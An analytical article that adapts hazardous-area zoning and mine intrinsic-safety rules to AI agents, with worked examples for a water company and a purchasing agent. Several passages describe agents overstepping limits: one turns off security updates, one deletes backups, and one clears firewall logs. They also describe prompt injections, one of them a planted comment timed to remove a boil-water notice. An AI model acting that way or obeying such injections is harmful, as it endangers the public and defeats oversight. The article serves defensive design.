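The rule also shows why classifying places one at a time is not enough. Gas engineers rarely face this problem, because a pressure gauge is in only one room at a time, but an agent can work in several systems at once. Suppose a company has a public inbox, a store of contracts and a system for publishing documents. An agent working in only one of them may lack at least one side of the triangle, but an agent with credentials for all three can read an attacker's email, find a contract and publish it. The company should therefore classify the combination as a place of its own.

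### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also tells them never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps the same limit.

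If organisations strictly followed this advice and gave agents only low-risk tasks, they would need only two classes of place, one open to agents and one closed. But the agencies evidently expect many organisations to go further, because they also recommend controls for much riskier work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. They also tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

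*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber security agency CISA and partners from several countries, gives more specific advice for industrial plants. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The document arranges AI uses by the Purdue model, a long-established way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business systems at levels 4 and 5.

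Predictive models trained on plant data typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, are typically found at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They recommend sending data out of the control network so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to it, limiting how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

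These levels are the closest thing to a zone map in the official advice, because they describe the network and don't depend on which AI system someone installs there. But a level shows how close a computer is to the machinery, which is only a rough guide to the harm an agent could do there. Giving an agent access to a customer database at level 4 may be more dangerous than giving it access to a temperature sensor at level 0.

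### One water company, two assessors

A hypothetical water company wants to use an agent in four places. The first step is to find the worst wrong action the agent could take in each place and describe it using the measures above, with Khlaaf's categories for severity.

| Place and permitted actions | Worst wrong action | Severity and reach | Can anyone undo it? | Untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
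| Test system: everything | Delete all the test data | Minor; a few testers | Yes, from a copy | None |
| Public website: edit pages | Remove a warning to boil tap water | Critical; thousands of homes | The page, but not the illness | Customers' comments |
| Records database: read, edit, delete, export | Send out bank details and addresses | Critical; every customer | No | Notes copied from customers' emails |
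| Chlorine controls: change the dose | Make the water unsafe | Catastrophic; everyone supplied | The dose, but not what people have drunk | Very little |

Next, two assessors estimate how many hours a year each place is in a hazardous condition. Both are competent and have the same documents.

| Place | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | 0: the customers are invented | 672: testers load real records for one week every quarter |
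| Public website | 144: two boil-water notices a year, three days each | 8,760: a false payment page could rob customers on any day |
| Records database | 20: deletion is serious only when backups are down | 8,760: nobody can take back leaked data |
| Chlorine controls | 40: a separate device blocks overdoses except during maintenance | 8,760: the device does not block doses that are too low to kill bacteria |

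Under HSE's hourly thresholds for gas, the first assessor would classify the test system as non-hazardous and the other three places as Zone 1. The second would classify the test system as Zone 1 and the other three as Zone 0. Their estimates for the database differ by a factor of 438. Dutch and German guidance differ by a factor of only five on where Zone 0 begins.

Searching the test system for real names would settle that argument. The other disagreements arise because the assessors have different wrong actions in mind. Requiring assessors to consider every action the credential allows would settle most of these in favour of the second assessor. The company could then get a milder class by narrowing the credential. If the agent cannot export records or send messages, it has no direct way to leak the records, and the first assessor's figure of 20 hours becomes much more reasonable.

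Rules won't remove every disagreement. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, includes two AI systems that detect anomalies in an electricity grid's operating data. The Commission classifies one as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution and shutdown. It classifies the other as not high-risk because a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the operator's decision. An engineer could easily describe the same product either way.

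The example also shows why the class has to include severity. By the first assessor's hours, the chlorine controls are less hazardous than the website, although a mistake with the chlorine could kill people. Gas zones leave out consequences, which is tolerable in a refinery because the harm is always a fire or an explosion. An agent's wrong action might misspell a name or poison a town, so the number of hours alone is a poor measure of the hazard.

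One remedy is to list hours for each level of severity. A wrong action on the website could perhaps do major harm during all 8,760 hours of the year, but critical harm during only 144. Listing hours this way would also resolve much of the assessors' disagreement about the website, since each was right about a different level of harm.

### When hazard and error are connected

Multiplying hazardous hours by a spark rate works for gas because leaks and sparks are usually unrelated. For agents, this assumption often fails.

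An agent can create the hazardous condition in which it then acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to keep a system running for as long as possible, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Any mistake it makes afterwards is more dangerous. At the water company, an agent that tidies up storage might delete the backups and go on working in the database. The assessor arrived at 20 hours by assuming that backups fail for unrelated reasons. Gas engineers face the same problem when a pump leaks and sparks in the same breakdown, but for them it is a special case.

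An attacker can also choose when the agent misbehaves. A prompt injection in a comment on the website could tell the agent to behave normally until a boil-water notice appears and then remove the notice. The agent might behave perfectly for months, but nobody could use that record to predict what it will do when a notice appears.

Khlaaf raises a related objection to the whole calculation. Hardware parts fail at random, at a rate engineers can measure, but software failures are systematic because they have a cause in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. If a phrase in a comment misleads one water company's agent, it will probably mislead the same agent at a hundred others, possibly all on the same day.

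Bensalem and colleagues' first method for calculating without assuming independence is to multiply conditional probabilities. In their system, this is the chance that the first layer works, times the chance that the second works given that the first did, and so on. The method is exact, but someone has to measure the conditional probabilities, and they list estimating these from an agent's connected runs as an open problem.

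The second method adds up the layers' chances of failure and needs no other information. If each of three layers works 99 per cent of the time, all three work at the same time at least 97 per cent of the time, however their failures are related. But if each works only 60 per cent of the time, the chances of failure add up to 120 per cent and the result is useless.

### How much a stricter class can absorb

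Defenders of zoning could reply that the classes are broad, so a cautious assessor can leave room for some dependence. This is true up to a point that simple arithmetic can show. Let *H* be the hazardous hours a year and *s* the average number of wrong actions per hour. Let *k* be how many times more frequent wrong actions are during hazardous hours than on average. Then:

expected harmful events per year = *H* × *s* × *k*

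If hazard and error are independent, *k* is 1. For the website, with its 144 hours a year, an agent that makes one wrong edit of the worst kind every 10,000 hours would cause an expected 144 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0144 harmful events a year, or about one every 70 years.

By HSE's classification, the website is in the band from 10 to 1,000 hours. If the company admits only agents that are good enough for the top of that band, it can tolerate a *k* of 1,000 ÷ 144, or about 7. A place with 900 hours would be in the same band but have almost no margin, so the protection depends on where in the band a place is.

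The company could also treat the website as hazardous all year. It could then tolerate a *k* of 8,760 ÷ 144, or about 61. This classification covers the worst timing, in which every wrong edit happens while a notice is up, causing 0.876 harmful events a year. It also covers an agent that creates extra hazardous hours, because a year has only 8,760 hours. The severity rating would also have to assume the worst state that the agent could bring about.

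Even this does not cover an attacker who causes additional wrong actions. If a prompt injection succeeds during both of the year's notices, there are two harmful events, which is 139 times the figure for independent errors and more than twice what the strictest class allows for. No class based on hours can fix this, because the attack changes *s*. The company has to keep untrusted content away from the agent or limit what the agent can do.

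Caution also has drawbacks. If every place that an attacker might target counts as hazardous all year, most live systems will end up in the strictest class. The classes will then no longer show which places are safer, and staff will start asking for exceptions, like the employer who wanted to take an ordinary floor cleaner into a Zone 1 hangar.

A check at the time of action, as in Bensalem and colleagues' second layer, would avoid some of this. The company could let the agent edit the website on ordinary days and withdraw its credential as soon as a boil-water notice goes up. An attacker would then gain nothing by waiting for the notice. But the check would have to read the notice's status from a record that the agent cannot change, such as the log kept by the staff who test the water. If it relied on the website, an agent that can edit the website could remove the notice and appear to be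 back in a safe place.

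## How intrinsic safety deals with faults no one has foreseen

Putting a place in a stricter zone doesn't help much if nobody can say how often the equipment there will fail. Intrinsic safety avoids this problem by making the failures harmless. An assessor assumes that parts of a circuit have already failed, in the worst combination the rules allow, and checks that the energy still available cannot ignite the gas, so nobody has to predict why the circuit will fail.

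A resistor in a miner's gas detector might short-circuit because of damp, a manufacturing defect, a fall onto rock or something nobody has recorded. Whatever the cause, its resistance can't fall below zero, so the current can't rise above a value that an engineer can calculate from the rest of the circuit. If that current is too weak to ignite methane, the engineer doesn't need to foresee every cause of the short circuit.

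### Two faults on top of the worst normal conditions

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) approves electrical equipment for the gassy parts of American mines. Its *Criteria for the Evaluation and Test of Intrinsically Safe Apparatus* (2008), also known as ACRI2001, requires that a circuit be unable to ignite the most easily ignited mixture of methane and air, both in normal operation and with up to two independent faults. The circuit's hot surfaces must not ignite a layer of coal dust either. The assessor may try many different pairs of faults, but no more than two faults at a time across the whole system, however many separate units it contains, according to MSHA's guide for manufacturers (2015).

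"Normal operation" already means the worst normal conditions. The assessor uses the highest voltage a fresh battery can reach, so an alkaline cell counts as 1.65 volts although it is labelled 1.5. For mains-powered circuits, the assessor adds 20 per cent to the nominal voltage. The assessor also assumes that every component has the value within its tolerance that makes ignition most likely, and that the cables between units may break, short together, touch earth or have their polarity reversed, any number of times. MSHA treats these cable faults as normal because cables in a mine are likely to get damaged.

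### Which faults count

A fault is a defect or breakdown in any component, insulation or gap between conductors that could make the circuit less safe. An ordinary component may fail as an open circuit, which stops the current, as a short circuit, or at any resistance in between. If one breakdown causes others, the whole chain counts as a single fault.

The assessor may assume up to two countable faults. The assessor assumes non-countable faults in addition to these, because the design gives no adequate assurance against them.

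For example, in a circuit of up to 10 volts, MSHA requires 1.5 millimetres between bare conductors, measured along the surface of the insulation. It treats a smaller gap differently depending on whether the gap is at least a third of that distance.

| Gap between the conductors | What the assessor assumes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 mm or more | They will not short together |
| 0.5 mm to just under 1.5 mm | They may short, which uses up one of the two faults |
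| Under 0.5 mm | They are already touching, which uses up no fault |

The first two rows apply only if a sealed enclosure, a coating or something equivalent keeps dust off the conductors. Otherwise the assessor may treat the conductors as shorted together without counting that as one of the allowed faults.

Charging contacts on the outside of a device get similar treatment. The assessor tries to touch them with a metal disc 18 millimetres across and 1.2 millimetres thick, about the size of an American dime. If the disc can bridge the two contacts, the assessor treats a short between them as part of normal operation. If one contact sits in a recess that the disc can't reach into, a short counts as one fault. If each contact has its own recess of this kind, a short counts as two faults.

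### Parts that the assessor may trust

If every part could fail, a designer would have to provide three of everything. The designer can avoid some of this duplication by using protective components, which are built and tested so that the assessor may assume they will not fail dangerously.

A current-limiting resistor can qualify if it is of a type that gains resistance when it fails, such as a metal-film resistor. It must also either run at no more than two-thirds of its rated power under the highest voltage that a fault could put across it, or pass a test at 1.5 times that voltage without its resistance falling by more than 10 per cent. The resistor may still burn out, but this only breaks the circuit.

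Some protective assemblies contain duplicate components. The shunt diode barrier, for example, goes between ordinary equipment in a safe area and a circuit in the gassy part of the mine. Its Zener diodes conduct above a set voltage and divert the excess to earth. A resistor limits the current that can reach the mine circuit, and in some designs a fuse cuts the supply before the diodes burn out. The diodes come in pairs, so the barrier still works if one fails open.

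To assess the barrier, MSHA assumes that 250 volts, or a higher voltage if the manufacturer specifies one, may reach it from the safe side. Even if the equipment on that side is a computer with millions of lines of code, nobody needs to work out how it might put mains voltage on a signal wire.

The same method works inside a device. A voltage converter can be complicated, and an assessor may struggle to find the worst output it could produce with two faults. The manufacturers' guide suggests adding a fuse, a resistor and duplicate Zener diodes after the converter to keep the output at a safe level even if the converter is faulty.

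A part does not qualify just because it usually works. MSHA warns that even the fastest fuse is too slow to prevent a spark from igniting gas, so designers may use a fuse only to protect other parts from overheating. MSHA also does not rely on one type of resettable thermal switch, because nobody has adequately established how long these switches last or how they fail. Designers may use them, but the assessor assumes they can fail.

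### A worked example

When a circuit breaks, the energy stored in an inductor, such as the coil in a mine bell, can go into a spark. That energy is E = ½LI², where L is the inductance in henries and I is the current in amperes. MSHA accepts simple circuits that store less than 0.3 millijoules (mJ), which it gives as the minimum energy needed to ignite methane in air.

Suppose a 6-volt battery with an internal resistance of 6 ohms feeds a coil of 1 millihenry through two resistors of 9 ohms each. The coil's own resistance is small enough to ignore. In normal operation:

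I = 6 ÷ (6 + 9 + 9) = 0.25 A

E = ½ × 0.001 × 0.25² ≈ 0.00003 J, or 0.03 mJ

The table shows what happens as the resistors short, and what changes if the designer adds a third.

| Resistors shorted | Circuit with two resistors | Circuit with three resistors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 A, 0.03 mJ | 0.18 A, 0.02 mJ |
| One | 0.40 A, 0.08 mJ | 0.25 A, 0.03 mJ |
| Two | 1.00 A, 0.50 mJ | 0.40 A, 0.08 mJ |

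With two resistors, the circuit is safe after one fault but exceeds the 0.3 mJ limit after two. The third resistor lowers the energy after two faults to 0.08 mJ. If all three shorted, the energy would again be 0.5 mJ, but the rules don't require the assessor to consider a third countable fault.

Small mistakes in construction can undo this. If the ends of one resistor are only 0.4 millimetres apart on the circuit board, the assessor treats that resistor as already shorted. The two countable faults then remove the other two resistors, and the circuit fails.

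An underrated resistor could have the same effect. After two shorts, the last resistor carries 0.4 amperes and gives off 0.4² × 9 = 1.44 watts. If it is rated at 1 watt, it is overloaded and must be tested. If it shorts under that load, its failure is treated as a result of the earlier faults and doesn't count as an additional fault. A resistor rated at 1.5 watts would avoid the problem.

The designer could instead use a single protective resistor of 18 ohms. It would give off about 1.1 watts, so by the two-thirds rule it would need a rating of at least 1.7 watts. The assessor could then assume that it never shorts, and the energy would stay at 0.03 mJ. This circuit is simpler, but its safety depends on that assumption.

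### The three international levels

Outside American mining, most countries use the IEC's standard for intrinsic safety or a national version of it. *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus*, by Homce, Waynert and colleagues, explains the standard's three levels of protection. Level ia requires safety with up to two faults and is the closest match to the American mining rules. Level ib requires safety with only one fault. Level ic is the least strict and differs from ib most notably in having no safety factor.

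Zone 0, where an explosive atmosphere is present for long periods, requires ia, while Zone 1 requires at least ib. In coal mines in Queensland, Australia, portable intrinsically safe equipment must be ia wherever methane is likely to exceed 2 per cent of the air, but ib is enough in the next zone down, which generally covers 0.5 to 2 per cent. American mines have only two types of area, one that requires approved equipment and one that generally doesn't, so MSHA has no equivalent of ib or ic.

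By the simple energy test, the circuit with two resistors would be good enough for ib but not ia, so it could go into Zone 1 but would need the third resistor for Zone 0. The number of faults a device must survive depends on how often gas is likely to be around it.

### Safety factors and the spark test

Calculations can be slightly wrong, and a laboratory can't reproduce every condition in a mine. Assessors therefore multiply the energy by a safety factor of 1.5, both for normal operation and for one fault. In the example, 0.08 mJ after one fault becomes 0.12 mJ, still well below the limit. According to MSHA's *Spark Ignition Test* (2016), the factor is meant to make the laboratory circuit demonstrably more likely to cause ignition than the equipment in the field.

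The rules require no safety factor on energy when there are two faults, because two independent faults are already unlikely to occur together.

The international standard applies its factor of 1.5 to voltage or current. Energy rises with the square of either, so this amounts to a factor of 2.25 on energy. *An Evaluation of the Relative Safety of U.S. Mining Explosion-Protected Equipment* (Calder, Snyder and Burr, 2017) gives the example of a 10-volt circuit with a capacitor, a component that stores energy as electric charge. Under the American factor, the capacitor can be as large as about 1,500 microfarads, but under the international factor only about 100. The gap is so large because the safe capacitance falls very steeply as voltage rises.

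This relation comes from ignition curves, which are graphs of the current or voltage needed to ignite the gas in circuits of a given kind. They continue the work that Wheeler and Thornton began with mine bells. The assessor finds the worst case for the circuit, applies any safety factor and compares the result with the curve. The circuit passes if the result is below 90 per cent of the curve and needs a spark test if it is between 90 and 100 per cent. It fails without a test if the result is 100 per cent or more.

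Circuits that are too complicated for the curves also need the spark test. Four thin tungsten wires turn inside a chamber filled with air and 8.3 per cent methane. They sweep across a slotted cadmium disc, making and breaking the circuit. The test lasts 1,000 revolutions, with the polarity reversed halfway through, and MSHA says this produces at least 4,000 sparks. The circuit fails if it ignites the gas even once.

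If there is no ignition, the apparatus itself may be at fault. Technicians therefore connect a calibration circuit before and after the test, and it must ignite the gas within 400 revolutions each time. For circuits with coils, the calibration circuit has a 24-volt supply, an inductance of 100 millihenries and a current of 106 milliamperes, so by the formula above it stores 0.56 mJ. If the calibration circuit doesn't ignite the gas after the test, the circuit under test has not passed, even if it went through all 1,000 revolutions without an ignition. MSHA reports that humidity, air pressure, worn wires and carbon deposits on the disc can all cause the calibration to fail. An ignition during the test counts as a failure even without a calibration, since a poorly working apparatus could hardly make a safe circuit look dangerous.

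The example circuit with two shorted resistors stores 0.5 mJ, not much less than the calibration circuit. This is over the 0.3 mJ limit. Its designer could still ask for a spark test, but would be unwise to count on the circuit passing.

Even a valid pass leaves some uncertainty. If each spark independently has a chance *p* of igniting the gas, the chance of no ignition in *n* sparks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* sparks without an ignition, one can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below that value. This result is called the rule of three. For 4,000 sparks, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,300.

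The test represents a much rarer situation than a device sparking all day in explosive gas, for which passing it would be a poor guarantee. In the test, the circuit has its worst permitted faults and the gas is at a concentration that ignites very easily.

### The American and international rules compared

Homce and colleagues worked for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which wanted to know whether American mines could safely use portable devices certified under the international standard. They completed the research in 2012, when manufacturers had to meet MSHA's own criteria to sell intrinsically safe equipment to these mines.

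The immediate benefit of a change looked small. Homce and colleagues found 207 approved portable devices on sale for American mines, and another 60 with a comparable foreign certificate but no American approval. Only three of those 60, a digital camera, a handheld computer and a barcode scanner, could do something that no approved device could. The case for change rested more on future products, since fewer manufacturers may design for a small market with its own rules.

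They then compared the two sets of rules line by line, with the help of two consultants, an MSHA specialist and experts from four testing laboratories. They used the American edition of the international standard and put back the mining provisions that its editors had removed.

Of the 362 numbered sections in MSHA's criteria, 68 had nothing to do with portable devices, 188 had an effective equivalent in the international standard, and 44 were less strict than that standard. Another 66 either looked stricter or could not be compared properly by the team. (Some sections contain several provisions and appear in more than one group, so the groups total more than 362.) The 66 sections amounted to 28 technical points.

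The team judged 11 of these points substantive but could not tell whether they would affect safety in practice. Some examples:

- MSHA runs the spark test on direct-current circuits for 1,000 revolutions, against 400 under the international standard.
- MSHA requires a 50 per cent margin on the current and voltage that a fuse can interrupt. The international standard requires none.
- MSHA forbids plugs that fit the wrong socket if the mistake could make the circuit unsafe. The international standard also accepts clear identification, such as colour coding, which may be hard to see in a dark and dusty mine.

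The other 17 points seemed unlikely to matter. For example, MSHA does not accept Phillips screws on certain battery housings, because its criteria call for fasteners that people can't undo with everyday objects.

MSHA's engineers reviewed the list informally and disagreed with parts of it. For example, they thought the higher temperatures that the international standard allows for small components mattered more than the team had suggested. They also named two other differences worth investigating, in the ignition curves and the drop tests.

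One reason for the uncertainty is that the data behind many of the rules have disappeared, according to Calder and colleagues, two of whom worked for NIOSH. They report that committees wrote most of the rules forty or fifty years earlier. They did trace the origin of one figure, the international standard's assumption that a fuse may let through 1.7 times its rated current indefinitely. British researchers had tried to measure a suitable factor more than fifty years earlier, but their results varied so much that experts settled on 1.7 as a reasonable compromise.

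Calder and colleagues conclude that the two sets of rules protect miners equally well, because the larger international safety factor more than makes up for the points on which MSHA is stricter. This is plausible for rules about energy, such as how close a circuit may come to the ignition curve, but less convincing for the plugs. If a miner connects the wrong power supply, the circuit is no longer the one to which the assessor applied the safety factor of 2.25.

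### What a record without ignitions can show

The line-by-line comparison was inconclusive, so Homce and colleagues also looked at what had happened in mines. They found no known case of an approved intrinsically safe device igniting gas or dust in an American mine since MSHA adopted its criteria in 1995. They also found none involving certified devices in Australian mines since 2000 or South African mines since 2005, the years by which those countries' mines had fully adopted the international standard.

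To see how much this meant, they estimated a year's device use in each country's underground coal mines from the number of miners, their hours and the number of devices each miner used. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to that single year.

| Country | Standard | Device-hours in a year | Upper limit on ignitions (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | MSHA | 270 million (2010) | 1 in 90 million hours |
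| Australia | International | 20 million (2011) | 1 in 6.7 million hours |
| South Africa | International | 13 million (2010) | 1 in 4.3 million hours |

More years without an ignition would lower these limits. If use had been steady, Australia's 12 years and South Africa's 7 would add up to about 331 million device-hours, which would lower the limit to one ignition per 110 million device-hours. At that limit, the 270 million device-hours a year in American mines would still produce about 2.4 ignitions a year. Nothing suggests that internationally certified devices are nearly that dangerous, but the record is too short to rule it out.

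Homce and colleagues concluded that the two standards had provided an equivalent level of safety. The figures are compatible with this, but because both records are zero, they are also compatible with one standard being several times safer than the other.

Most of the hours were also a weak test. Queensland's highest-risk zone begins at 2 per cent methane, while an explosion needs about 5 per cent, so even a device in that zone may never be exposed to an explosive mixture. If one device-hour in 10,000 was spent in explosive gas, the American figure would shrink from 270 million hours to 27,000, and the upper limit would rise to one ignition per 9,000 hours of exposure.

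Very few of those devices, perhaps none, would have had two dangerous faults at the time. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the record about the two-fault case, which the criteria were designed to cover. The evidence for that case comes from the energy calculations and the spark test.

The record is also partly testimony. For Australia, the study relies on James Birch, a retired manager of a Queensland testing centre, who knew of no such ignition, and on members of a standards committee who said the same. For South Africa, it relies on Paul Meanwell, the former chair of the country's IEC secretariat, and on an industry association's committee. These people were well placed to hear of an accident, but an explosion can destroy the device that caused it, and investigators may blame something else. If the experts heard of only half of all ignitions, the upper limits for their countries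 would double.

MSHA has since accepted much of the case for change. Since 9 January 2025, its *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024) has let manufacturers choose between the agency's own requirements and eight American standards, most of them national editions of the international ones. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, accepts the intrinsic-safety standards only at level ia. MSHA had also proposed accepting the IEC's own versions, but dropped the proposal because they lack certain American electrical and safety requirements and might not protect well enough against fire and explosion.

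### Which unknowns the method leaves out

Intrinsic safety protects against faults with unforeseen causes as long as their effects stay within known bounds. Within those bounds, it covers a shorted resistor whether damp or a careless repair caused the short, and it covers a software error that makes a computer send too much voltage to a barrier. The protection fails if the bounds are wrong.

They may be wrong because energy reaches the gas by a route nobody has considered. An assessor works from a list of possible ignition sources, such as discharging capacitors, interrupted coils, melting wires and hot components, and someone had to discover each of these first. Many alarms, for instance, contain a piezoelectric crystal, which can produce hundreds of volts when something strikes it, even with no battery connected. A designer who calculated only the energy from the battery would miss this,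 so MSHA requires a separate impact test. Watts's experiment with the steel file was similar, because his condenser made the spark harmless only until the wires had steel on them.

The assumptions about protective components may also be false. If the single 18-ohm resistor in the example did short, that one failure would raise the stored energy from 0.03 to 0.5 mJ. With three ordinary resistors, all three would have to short to produce the same result. When the assessor trusts a single component, the circuit's safety therefore depends on how good the tests on that component are.

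A device may also have more faults than the two the assessor assumed. It usually keeps working with one shorted resistor, so that fault can go unnoticed for years while others develop. According to Calder and colleagues, the chance that a protection has failed is proportional to 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate and t is the time since someone last checked it.

Suppose each of the three resistors has a 1 per cent chance of shorting per year, which is much higher than for a real resistor. After one year, the chance that all three have shorted is about one in a million. After ten years without a check, it is about one in 1,200. These figures assume independent failures. If all three resistors came from the same bad batch, the true chance could be far higher, and an assessment that considers at most two faults would not reveal this.

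Even so, intrinsic safety compares well with the alternatives. Calder and colleagues cite an estimate that, other things being equal, equipment that stays safe with two faults is several orders of magnitude less likely to fail than equipment in an explosion-proof enclosure. Gas can get into such an enclosure and explode, but the heavy walls and specially shaped joints stop the flame from reaching the gas outside.

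Mines still need these enclosures because intrinsic safety works only at low power. For circuits without coils, MSHA calibrates its spark apparatus by checking that a 24-volt supply limited to 1.45 amperes ignites methane. If a resistor sets that limit, the supply can deliver at most about 9 watts, roughly what a household LED bulb uses. A sensor can easily run on that, but a motor that cuts coal needs far more.

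Some equipment in American mines has neither kind of protection. MSHA allows battery boxes that can weigh more than 4,500 pounds and have vents to release battery gas. Calder and colleagues point out that methane can enter through the vents and that a loose terminal inside could make a spark strong enough to ignite it. Intrinsically safe radios and gas detectors don't reduce this risk, because each limits only its own energy.

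## Limiting the harm an agent can do whatever it decides

An engineer assessing a mine radio has to predict what the circuit can do after a resistor fails, but not why the resistor will fail. This approach would suit AI agents, because nobody can list every reason why a model might make a wrong decision. An assessor would assume that the agent does the worst thing open to it, then work out how much harm it could do before something other than the agent stopped it.

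### The parts and their counterparts

Most parts of an intrinsic-safety assessment have a fairly natural counterpart for agents.

| Intrinsic safety | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Energy available for a spark | Largest harm the agent can reach through its permissions |
| Barrier between ordinary equipment and the mine circuit | Gateway between the model and its tools |
| Non-countable fault, always assumed | Wrong decision by the model |
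| Countable fault | Failure of one control, such as a spending limit |
| Protective component | Control that the assessor may assume will not fail dangerously |
| Worst normal conditions, such as a fresh battery | Fullest bank account, longest gap between human checks |
| Ignition curve | None |

An agent's permissions are the actions that its credentials and tools allow. An assessor can estimate the greatest harm those permissions allow without knowing anything about the model. At present, that harm is often very large. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the person using them. An agent asked to fix a spelling mistake can therefore delete the company's live database if the developer using it has permission to do so.

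Even permissions chosen for a particular job can be too broad. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky* summarises an example from joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An agent has write access so that it can install security patches. Someone uses a single harmless-looking prompt to ask it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Investigators may need those logs after an attack. If the agent's credential had covered patches but not logs, the log cleanup would have failed regardless of who asked for it or why.

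The gateway is a program that all the agent's requests must pass through. To pay a bill, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks it against fixed rules. Only the gateway holds the bank credential. It can limit how much money and how many records leave the company, and how many actions the agent takes per hour. It can also hold back irreversible actions or make them reversible, for example by moving "deleted" files to an archive for 30 days.

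These rules have to be enforced outside the model. If a company writes "never pay more than £2,000" in the agent's instructions, a prompt injection may persuade the agent to ignore it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how an organisation may deploy an agent, recommends enforcing important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation wherever feasible. MSHA assumes that 250 volts may reach a mine barrier, whatever equipment is on the other side. Someone assessing a gateway would similarly assume that any request may arrive, in any order and at any speed the connection allows.

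A wrong decision is a non-countable fault because no model's design gives adequate assurance against it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* similarly advises security staff to assume that an attacker has already breached the model and to rely on controls outside it. Sophos sells security products, so it has an interest in recommending more controls. But it also pointed out that no mainstream agent software had yet adopted the more promising designs, such as CaMeL and Dual LLM, which keep the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools.

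An agent that handles thousands of requests will get some of them wrong in ordinary use, so its errors belong with the normal conditions. If a wrong decision were instead one of the two countable faults, the assessor could assume only one failed control alongside it.

Protective components are harder to find. A metal-film resistor qualifies partly because its resistance rises when it fails, which reduces the current. Software can be designed to fail in a similar way. In Cuneo and colleagues' example of a fictional bank, the system blocks new payments whenever a required payment control or the permanent record of payments stops working. A gateway that let payments through when it could not reach its list of approved suppliers would fail unsafely.

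### A purchasing agent

Suppose a small manufacturer lets an agent buy workshop supplies from a bank account that holds up to £300,000. A gateway enforces three controls:

- A payment cap of £2,000 per payment.
- A daily limit of £5,000 on all payments together, which resets at midnight.
- A list of approved suppliers, who have agreed to take back unwanted goods for a fee of 20 per cent. Money sent to anyone else is lost.

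Staff check the payments at nine o'clock every working morning and can stop the agent then. The worst normal conditions occur at Easter, when nobody checks between Thursday morning and Tuesday morning. That gap covers all or part of six dates, and the agent can spend £5,000 on each, so it can spend £30,000 before anyone looks, even if every control works. If it spends it all on unwanted goods from approved suppliers, the company loses 20 per cent, or £6,000.

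The owners decide that they can bear a loss of £20,000. The table shows the worst loss for each combination of up to two failed controls. The last column gives the losses for a redesigned version of the system.

| Failed controls | Most the agent can spend | Worst loss | Worst loss after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Payment cap | £30,000 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
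| Supplier list | £30,000 | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Daily limit | £300,000 | £60,000 | £3,000 |
| Payment cap and supplier list | £30,000 | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Payment cap and daily limit | £300,000 | £60,000 | £3,000 |
| Daily limit and supplier list | £300,000 | £300,000 | £15,000 |

The original design is acceptable only if everything works or only the payment cap fails. With one failure the loss can reach £60,000, and with two it can reach the whole £300,000.

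The payment cap doesn't change the worst-case loss in any row. The daily limit restricts the total while it works, and if it fails, the agent can still empty the account in 150 payments of £2,000. The cap is still worth having because it would catch an ordinary mistake, such as ordering 1,000 drill sets when the workshop needs 10.

The owners might first try cutting the daily limit to £1,000. This reduces the loss with no failures from £6,000 to £1,200, but the worst loss with two failures is still £300,000, because the assessor assumes that the daily limit is one of the controls that failed. Likewise, a bigger resistor doesn't help once it has shorted.

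A better remedy is to keep less money behind the controls. The owners open a separate account at another bank, with no overdraft and no link to the main account. A member of staff tops it up by hand to at most £15,000. The most the agent can spend between top-ups, even with two failures, is then £15,000, a loss the owners can bear. The resistance of the brass-wound mine bell limited the current in much the same way.

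This result depends on treating the £15,000 balance as a protective component. If the bank offered automatic top-ups from the main account, leaving them on would be one fault. If the daily limit also failed, the agent could again spend £300,000 and the company could lose £60,000, even with a working supplier list. The assessor can rule this out only if neither the agent nor the gateway can top up the account, and the bank reliably refuses payments that exceed the balance.

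The member of staff also has to check the payments before adding money. Someone who refilled the account every week without checking could allow losses of 52 × £15,000 = £780,000 in a year. The redesign can also delay purchases, because three days of buying at the daily limit empty the account and the agent then has to wait for a top-up.

### What governments and researchers recommend

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommended robust sandboxes and networks that block all connections except those on an approved list. It also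 wanted organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

The NCSC's closest equivalent to stored energy is the "blast radius", or how far the damage from an agent could spread. The NCSC told organisations to include every key, access grant and logged-in session in it. This is sound advice, because an agent with a forgotten login to the main bank account could bypass the £15,000 limit.

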